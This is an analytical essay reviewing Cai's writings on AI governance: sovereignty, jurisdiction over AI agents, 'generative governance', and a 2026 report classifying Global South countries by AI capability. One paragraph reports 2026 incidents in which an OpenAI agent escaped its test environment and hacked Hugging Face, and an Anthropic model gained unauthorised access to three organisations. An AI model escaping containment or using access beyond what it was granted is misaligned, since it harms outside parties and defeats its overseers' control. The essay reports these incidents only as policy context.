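This agenda partly answers the objection that rivals will not cooperate. Cai told Wu that the desire for alignment vanishes when strategic interests are at stake, but according to the August commentary, a shared fear of disaster can be enough for limited cooperation. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold more. Cai prioritises human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already affirmed in November 2024.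 These results are modest, since agreeing to talk is easier than agreeing on a test for dangerous models. The EU, which *Triadic Contest* casts as a broker, has no part in the August agenda.

### Sovereignty at home and abroad

China has long defended cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs the internet within its borders. Cai told Wu that this does not conflict with global governance, because sovereignty determines who is responsible for data and infrastructure inside a country, while global governance coordinates between countries. Cai calls the Chinese system a hybrid, in which the state sets the strategy and private platforms help carry it out.

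The two levels are harder to separate when a Shanghai company sells an AI system in Paris than when a Shanghai data centre serves Chinese customers. China has authority over the company and the EU has authority over the sale, so each can claim a sovereign right to regulate the same product. Cai proposes making different governance systems interoperable, but this does not settle which rule applies when they conflict.

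In the August commentary, Cai describes a broader idea, digital sovereignty, which China set out in a July 2026 position paper for a UN forum. It includes the right of states to choose their own path in AI, decide which technologies they adopt, and take an equal part in international rule-making. Cai adds that these rights mean little without material resources such as 5G networks, which cover 84% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. But a right to choose technologies must include a right to refuse them, and the United States could cite that right to keep Chinese models out. China's paper opposes "exclusionary arrangements", but Cai does not explain how to tell a legitimate refusal from an exclusionary one.

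### When AI agents act

*Triadic Contest* gives companies a secondary role, as extensions of national power. Cai's interview with Guancha.cn is more realistic about their separate interests. Nvidia wants to go on selling less advanced chips to China, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta favours open models. Cai also reports that all such firms worry about who is responsible when a model makes a mistake: the developer, the business that deployed it or the user.

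That question is at the centre of *Ontological Reconstruction and Governance Transformation of Cyberspace* (2026), which Cai published in issue 2 of the Chinese journal *Contemporary World* on 10 February. Cai's earlier article there, *International Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was about power relations between states. The newer one is about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Cai argues that rules for the internet assume that officials can identify who acted, trace the act to them, and predict roughly how people will behave. These assumptions suited a network that people used to exchange information, but Cai thinks they fail in what the article calls a "global intelligent action domain", where AI systems act as well.

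The first change, Cai says, is that an act can come from a whole system instead of one person's intention, because an agent can write code, adjust its plans and trigger decisions on other platforms. This makes it harder to decide which country has jurisdiction. In Cai's example, a model runs on a cloud platform in country A with data from country B. It uses an agent in country C to launch an automated phishing attack on users in country D, and the attack triggers abnormal trades on an exchange in country E.

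All five countries could claim that part of the crime took place on their territory. Jurisdiction based on nationality is no help until investigators find an offender. A state can also claim jurisdiction to protect its vital interests, as country E might if the trades threatened its financial system, but other states may make competing claims. Cai predicts that either several countries will pursue the case at once or none will, and that new agreements or amended laws cannot fundamentally solve the problem.

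That conclusion is too strong for this example. Somebody presumably gave the system its goal, paid for the cloud account and hoped to profit. Country D has victims and country E has trading records, so both have ordinary grounds to investigate. Country A can order the cloud company to produce its logs. Criminals sent phishing messages through several countries long before AI agents existed, and police forces were slow to cooperate then too. More than 60 states signed a UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, partly to make such cooperation easier.

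A harder case is an agent that does something nobody told it to do. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office demanded information from both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It is clear which companies built the agents, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

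These incidents were fairly easy to trace because the developers disclosed them. Tracing would be much harder if an unknown person had downloaded an open model, removed its safeguards and run it on rented computers. Cai's argument is strongest for such models. It also complicates Cai's support for open Chinese models, although Cai suggested to Guancha.cn that companies should open different technologies to different degrees. Someone can still be responsible for an act that is hard to trace. In the abstract of *Cyberspace Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cai had insisted that accountability still depends on people.

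The second change concerns time. Cai argues that models keep changing through new data, feedback and updates, so a model may behave differently from one moment to the next. Agents act within milliseconds, and restoring an earlier version of a model cannot undo a market panic or the spread of extremist material. Rules therefore arrive late, and legislators struggle even to define what they are regulating. For example, they have to decide whether a labelling law should cover deepfakes or everything that AI generates, and whether developers should disclose basic facts about a model or the origins of its training data.

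Cai is right that a rule against one kind of attack can soon be out of date. But many developers release models in numbered versions, which they can preserve and test, and they can keep records of what their agents do. Legislators can also write duties that do not depend on a particular technique, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

The third change is in where power lies. Governments used to control points of entry, for example by licensing a service or blocking a website. Cai thinks the more important decisions now come earlier, when developers choose training data and decide what a model should refuse and which other programs can connect to it. Cloud companies and open-source programmers also make some of these decisions. This is a stronger version of Cai's point about quasi-governance actors. States have a duty to keep order but lack enough power to do so, while international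 law places no matching duty on the companies that have that power.

Cai writes that governments respond by forcing companies to keep data within the country, register algorithms or submit models for export review, and that these measures further divide the world's technology. Cai does not name a country here, but China requires companies to store some data domestically and register some algorithms with the government, so the criticism applies to China too. The threat of EU fines also suggests that Cai underestimates the power of states, because a company that wants European customers has to listen to European regulators even if its programmers work elsewhere.

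### Generative governance

Cai's remedy is "generative governance", which means shaping the conditions under which AI systems act instead of waiting to punish what they do. In the February article, Cai calls for models that outsiders can audit, explain and monitor while they run. Developers would build in these features, platforms would control how information spreads, and computing suppliers would keep the infrastructure secure. Open-source communities would develop methods that others can check. States would set basic values and protect the public interest. The parties would keep reviewing the arrangements as the technology changed.

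Much of this is sensible, and some of it already exists. China requires security checks before companies release certain models, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them. Finding a dangerous ability in an audit before release is better than prosecuting the developer afterwards. But both systems depend on an authority that can demand information and impose penalties. Cai names no body that would do this internationally and relies on the main participants to keep one another in check. That may work while their interests align, but a developer who could gain by skipping an expensive audit would need some other reason to comply. The White House accord has a similar weakness while it remains voluntary.

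Cai also wants the boundaries of governance to follow technology more than territory. The unit of governance might be a family of models, a shared protocol, or a platform and everything connected to it. Participants in different countries could then work under the same arrangements. This would help because a fault in a widely used model affects its users everywhere, and one thorough audit could serve them all.

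Governing AI by technological boundaries fits poorly with digital sovereignty, though. If whoever controls a model family's design sets its rules, a ministry in Brazil that uses a Chinese or American model will have to follow rules written in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Technological boundaries could also entrench the separate stacks that Cai warns against in *Triadic Contest*, since each stack would become a unit of government as well as a set of products.

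The August commentary suggests a way to reconcile the two ideas. If governments agreed on common terms and procedures for safety tests, they could share the results for a model family while each kept the power to ban it or fine its developer. Joint testing would then be organised around the technology, while legal enforcement remained territorial. In the February article, Cai writes that cooperation can hold across sovereign borders as long as the rules inside a technological ecosystem are consistent, but does not say whose rules prevail when they are not.

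## The 2026 report on developing countries

*Triadic Contest* treats most of the world as a market for which three powers compete. Three months later, in *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) accepted that this account explains a good deal. But they objected that it reduces developing countries to adopters of EU rules, users of American technology or targets of Chinese cooperation. Guan Hang is a doctoral student at Fudan, and the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published the report in Chinese and English in July 2026.

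Cai and Guan define the Global South as countries outside the core of AI supply and rule-making. They argue that these countries are separating into layers by capability, and that what a government can do depends largely on its layer. In their view, the countries are neither passive rule-takers nor a bloc about to become a "third pole" beside the great powers. This argument corrects Cai's 2025 *China Daily* article, which mostly described developing countries as one disadvantaged group.

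The report treats China as an outside power, like the United States and the EU, and does not include it among the countries it classifies. Some other Fudan scholars see China differently. Yao and Li (2025), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance*, call it a prominent example of the Global South. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* ("The rise of 'sovereign AI' in the Global South and China's cooperative response"), call it a natural member.

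### Four asymmetries

Cai and Guan trace the sorting to four asymmetries, starting with infrastructure. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total, and many low-income countries lack the steady electricity that a data centre needs. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, against about 27% in low-income ones. The range within the Global South is just as wide, from about 32% in Rwanda to nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates. These shortages compound one another. People who are offline produce little useful data, a country without computing power cannot develop its own models, and a government without engineers struggles to regulate the systems it buys from abroad.

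The number of American data centres is uncertain. Cai and Guan give it as more than 5,400 in their introduction, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and as 4,438 a few pages later, citing the website Data Center Map. They do not explain the difference. (The Chinese text dates the website's figures to June 2026.) Africa's share is tiny on either count. A more serious weakness is that counting data centres gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus. By this measure China has 369 data centres and India 296, which would suggest they have nearly equal computing power, but Cai and Guan clearly do not think so.

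AI investment and model development are also concentrated. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI worldwide in 2025, including $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in Britain. Companies built more than 90% of that year's significant models, most of them in the United States or China. Cai and Guan argue that this investment also brings influence over rules, because the leading companies' safety practices and testing methods tend to become the standards everyone uses.

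The Chinese figure omits government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies. The Next Web (2026) notes the AI Index's own caveat that private totals probably understate China's spending for this reason. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* estimates that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Cai and Guan correctly label their figures as private but do not mention the caveat.

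The correction narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the funds had spent the whole sum in only ten years and kept up that pace in 2025, China's total would be about $31 billion, and the United States would lead by about 9 to 1 instead of 23 to 1. Adding American public money would change little, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. Kenya is far behind both countries on any of these figures. But counting only private money makes China look closer to Britain than to the United States, which understates China's power over the countries it supplies.

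Cai and Guan see three limits on how far models that anyone can download can help poorer countries get round these shortages. First, most "open-source" models are only open-weight, meaning that developers publish the numbers a model learned in training but not the training data or technical details. A ministry can run such a model and adapt it with local data, but it cannot independently audit the model or change its core behaviour much. Second, licences vary. Llama's restricts commercial services with more than 700 million monthly users, DeepSeek's has few restrictions, and the terms for Alibaba's Qwen depend on the version. Third, a model needs chips and engineers to run it, so "free to download is emphatically not free to use." The cost of chips and staff will be a problem for nearly all companies in Accra, far more than Llama's user limit will affect.

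Outside rules also spread unevenly. Governments that want European customers or development money tend to copy EU law on data protection and compliance. American influence comes through cloud services, chips, access to models, and technical standards. US presidents have reversed one another's orders on AI, but export controls on chips have lasted. Chinese influence comes through affordable infrastructure from Huawei and Alibaba, open models, and cooperation through the Digital Silk Road and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

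Most governments combine these sources, as Cai had noted in *Triadic Contest*, and may add ethical principles from UNESCO. Cai and Guan think this is pragmatic, but each country's regulators then have to deal with any contradictions. Governments with fewer staff are more likely to copy one template whole, and may impose the costs of European-style compliance before they have much of an AI industry.

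The last asymmetry is in multilateral influence. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the strongest voice where decisions are least binding. Their voice is strong in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are recommendations, but weak in technical standards bodies, export-control arrangements and bilateral technology deals.

This describes power well, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of exclusion. ISO standards are voluntary, and nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union. Poorer countries have little influence in these organisations mainly because they have few engineers to send, which money for training and travel could partly fix. But they have no part in the US government's decisions about who may buy advanced chips. Regional organisations can pool their members' efforts, but Cai and Guan note that the countries with most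 to gain from acting together have the fewest resources to organise it.

### Sorting countries into types

Cai and Guan use capability and policy orientation to explain why governments respond differently. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. They grade it as weak, medium or medium-high, with no "high" grade because almost no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all these areas. Orientation is a government's main priority: development, regional balance, sovereign autonomy, or safety and compliance. Combining the two gives a matrix of twelve cells, some of them for mixed or transitional cases, and Cai and Guan concentrate on four types.

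| Type | Capability | What governments try to do | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Use AI to improve farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Strategies without the means to carry them out |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keep their options open through non-binding regional guidelines | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN as a whole | Guidelines that weaker members cannot apply |
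| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Build national capacity and promote their own approach to rules | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | National interests that conflict with those of poorer states |
| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Fiji, Cambodia, Costa Rica, Uruguay | Dependence on others for technology, capital and rules |

Cai and Guan classify each country in three steps. They first look at two or three kinds of hard data on its capability. They then read its strategies, draft laws, budgets and cooperation agreements to find its main priority. Finally, they compare its capability with its priority, allowing for countries that behave differently on different issues.

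Cai and Guan list Egypt as sovereignty-shaping, a type they define by medium-high capability, while conceding that it is a hybrid. The figures suggest medium capability at best. Egypt ranks 52nd of 195 in Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are for AI, and 86th of 133 in the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation index. About 75% of Egyptians are online, and the country has 13 data centres, fewer than Kenya. Egypt's orientation is clearer, since its January 2025 strategy promotes "sovereign AI" and plans a national Arabic language model. Medium capability combined with sovereign autonomy would place Egypt in a transitional cell of the typology, for countries that adapt outside rules selectively and build some infrastructure of their own.

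The problem is clearer with Uruguay. It ranks 55th for readiness, only three places below Egypt, and does better than Egypt on innovation (62nd) and internet use (92%). It has 10 data centres for about 3.5 million people, while Egypt has 13 for more than 100 million. Cai and Guan still put Uruguay among the external-embedding countries, whose capability is supposed to be weak, though they call it a borderline case. Size and declared ambition seem to separate the two countries more than capability does. Egypt's large population and diplomatic networks give it influence that Uruguay lacks. Cai and Guan mention both of these advantages, but neither is one of their five kinds of capability.

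Because Cai and Guan rely on policy documents, they also count ambition twice. They treat a national strategy as evidence of both a country's orientation and its institutional capacity. Policy documents also raise a country's score in the readiness index, where Egypt received a perfect score for policy capability. Cai and Guan themselves warn that publishing a strategy does not make a government able to govern AI.

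They give no numerical boundaries between the grades either. They write that sovereignty-shaping and rule-balancing countries rank broadly in the top 60 for readiness, with a pronounced gap between them and the rest. Their table does not support this, since Mexico, which they class as sovereignty-shaping, ranks 77th, below Kenya (68th), Nigeria (70th) and Rwanda (74th).

Cai and Guan acknowledge that they cover only about 22 of more than 150 economies, use data from different years, and rely heavily on estimates to grade capability. Their types work better as descriptions of strategy than as measurements of capability. They chose types over a ranking because a ranking implies that every country is in the same race. Their own center, however, ranked 40 economies in an index released at the same Shanghai forum, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements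 Released for the First Time!* (2026).

### What governments are doing

The country studies are more convincing than the classification. Rwanda adopted Africa's first dedicated AI policy in 2023 and has the best governance score in sub-Saharan Africa, but it has only three data centres. Nigeria has more than 230 million people and a lively start-up scene, but building a data centre there costs about $15 million per megawatt. Kenya can build on M-Pesa, its mobile payment system, though only 35% of its people are online.

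ASEAN's preference for voluntary guidelines makes sense because its members differ so widely in readiness. Singapore ranks 7th globally and Cambodia 118th, so a binding regional law would probably fail in the least prepared countries. The guidelines give members a common vocabulary, and Singapore adds practical tools such as AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems.

India has budgeted about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme and has deployed more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. It still depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips. Brazil plans to spend about 23 billion reais and used its 2024 presidency of the G20 to link AI governance to development. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also talk about sovereignty, but they use energy wealth and foreign partnerships to become regional computing hubs. Cai and Guan point out that all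 four can speak for poorer countries in international meetings while competing for their own advantage.

In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft AI policy, then withdrew it because it contained citations that an AI system had invented. The draft proposed a national council, an ethics committee, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety institute and an insurance fund. Cai and Guan doubt that South Africa has the money or staff for them.

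### Coordination without a bloc

Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South will not form an organised third pole in the near term, because its members differ too much in capability, depend on different outside suppliers and want different rules. Cai and Guan instead expect its governments to coordinate issue by issue, taking common positions on matters such as affordable computing power, open models, local-language data or AI in public services. Countries would choose the forum that suits each issue, perhaps discussing computing power at the G20 and ethics at UNESCO.

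Cai and Guan make a strong case against a third pole, but their evidence for the alternative is thin. Their best example is a joint statement by India, Brazil and South Africa on digital public infrastructure, AI and data. The 2024 BRICS declaration also encouraged members to exchange policies and consult on capacity-building. G20 digital ministers called that year for stronger technological capacity in developing countries, and the African Union's AI strategy calls for data and models suited to African languages. Two other examples do not show governments coordinating, because India's AI programme is national and Masakhane, which develops African-language datasets, is a research network. Cai and Guan admit that most coordination has not gone beyond declarations and working groups, but still call the trajectory "unmistakable."

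The 2026 report mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) only as a body in preparation, but WAICO partly fits its forecast. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa signed the founding agreement and India did not, so the Global South did not act as a bloc. However, WAICO is a formal organisation that China proposed, which differs from the forecast of loose coordination among developing countries themselves.

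### Five proposals

Cai and Guan want international policy to move from stating principles to supplying capability. They propose:

- an AI Capability and Development Summit alongside the AI safety summits, with the G20, BRICS, the African Union, ASEAN and the Caribbean Community taking turns as host
- a financing window backed by development banks, UN agencies and richer Southern states, to fund a shared computing centre of at least 10,000 high-end GPUs in each region and train three to five regulators for each of the least developed countries within three years
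- mutual recognition of regulatory trials and testing tools in health, education, farming and climate adaptation, digital identity and cross-border payments, with joint purchasing of cloud services and models
- contracts without lock-in, which would let governments move their data, inspect models and change suppliers, and require suppliers to train local engineers
- phased regulation for the weakest states, starting with basic data protection, transparent procurement and training for regulators, and leaving high-risk systems and model evaluation until last

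Training a few regulators is the most practical of these ideas, because it is cheap and every later step depends on it. The computing centres would be much harder to build. Each would have about a quarter as many GPUs as India's national programme, but Cai and Guan do not estimate the cost or say who would provide the electricity. They also do not explain how the centres would keep getting chips when American export rules can interrupt the supply.

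Cai and Guan propose contract terms that would let host-country regulators audit a model's weights and the sources of its training data. By their own account, most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data, so the clause would exclude many of the models they want poorer countries to use. They also note that weak countries often have to accept whatever a supplier offers. Joint purchasing could help, because a supplier might refuse Fiji's terms but accept the same terms from the whole Pacific region.

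The English and Chinese abstracts differ on what inclusion requires. The English one says that the anchor of inclusive governance "is not seats at the table but capability provision." The Chinese one says that inclusion means both capability and a presence when decisions are made. The Chinese wording is better, because a country with well-trained regulators but no seat still has to follow rules that others wrote.

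### China as a supplier

Both versions apply the lock-in clauses to Chinese projects as well as American and European ones. Cai and Guan say that Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, like Google and Microsoft, bring technology and jobs but also tie countries to their data standards and platforms. They say that dependence on Chinese technology needs to be assessed case by case. They think the government has very little room to regulate in Cambodia, where Chinese and Japanese companies supply most of the AI market.

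Cai was less critical in 2025. The *China Daily* article presented Chinese training and open-source technology as contributions to developing countries and did not discuss dependence on China. The Chinese abstract of that year's longer article also says that China's approach could make global governance fairer and more inclusive. Cai and Guan still praise China's Global AI Governance Initiative as pioneering, so this is a change in emphasis more than in position. They deserve some credit for the change, since Alibaba Cloud's parent division co-organised the forum where Cai introduced the report series.

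Other researchers at the centre emphasise China's help more. Zhang and Chen favour combining open-source models with local deployment. Jiang Tianjiao warns in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026) that Southern countries send valuable data abroad for processing because they lack computing power, and that the benefits stay in the North. Cai and Guan's argument implies that a country could lose out similarly if the servers belonged to a Chinese company.

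### Catastrophic risk

Cai and Guan say that catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, ranks low among the concerns of many developing countries. They say these governments tend to care more about early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity. Many need affordable computing power and trained regulators more urgently than rules for frontier models they do not have. Cai and Guan call safety assessment indispensable, but they complain that international meetings treat development as an afterthought. They are probably right about what most ministries want, though they cite no survey of governments.

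But a country can be harmed by a dangerous model it does not own. If someone used a frontier model to help create a pathogen or attack widely used banking software, countries with few hospital beds and security engineers could be among the worst hit. They would also have little warning, because most of the people who test these models work elsewhere. Cai had made a similar point in *Triadic Contest*, which says that countries outside the great-power contest bear risks they did little to create. Yao and Li also write that the Global South urgently needs AI safety governance.

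Climate change offers a precedent. Fiji produces a negligible share of the world's emissions, but Cai and Guan note that it has considerable power to set the agenda in climate negotiations. Its exposure to climate change gives it a strong claim to be heard, and small states could make the same claim about AI.

A shortage of staff is the best reason for them to hold back. A government with five AI regulators should not assign one to study biological weapons while nobody checks the software in its hospitals. But it can take less demanding steps, such as supporting international rules for reporting serious incidents, asking for the results of safety tests done elsewhere, and requiring those results before it buys a model. Cai and Guan could add these steps to the first phase of their regulatory plan without asking any poor country to build a testing laboratory.

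Poorer countries benefit from open-weight models because they can download and keep them, so no foreign company can cut off access. But this also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to be good at designing weapons. Restricting its release might protect people in Nairobi from an attack, but it would leave Kenyan developers more dependent on foreign providers. Cai and Guan discuss open models in terms of access, licences and cost, and do not consider this trade-off.
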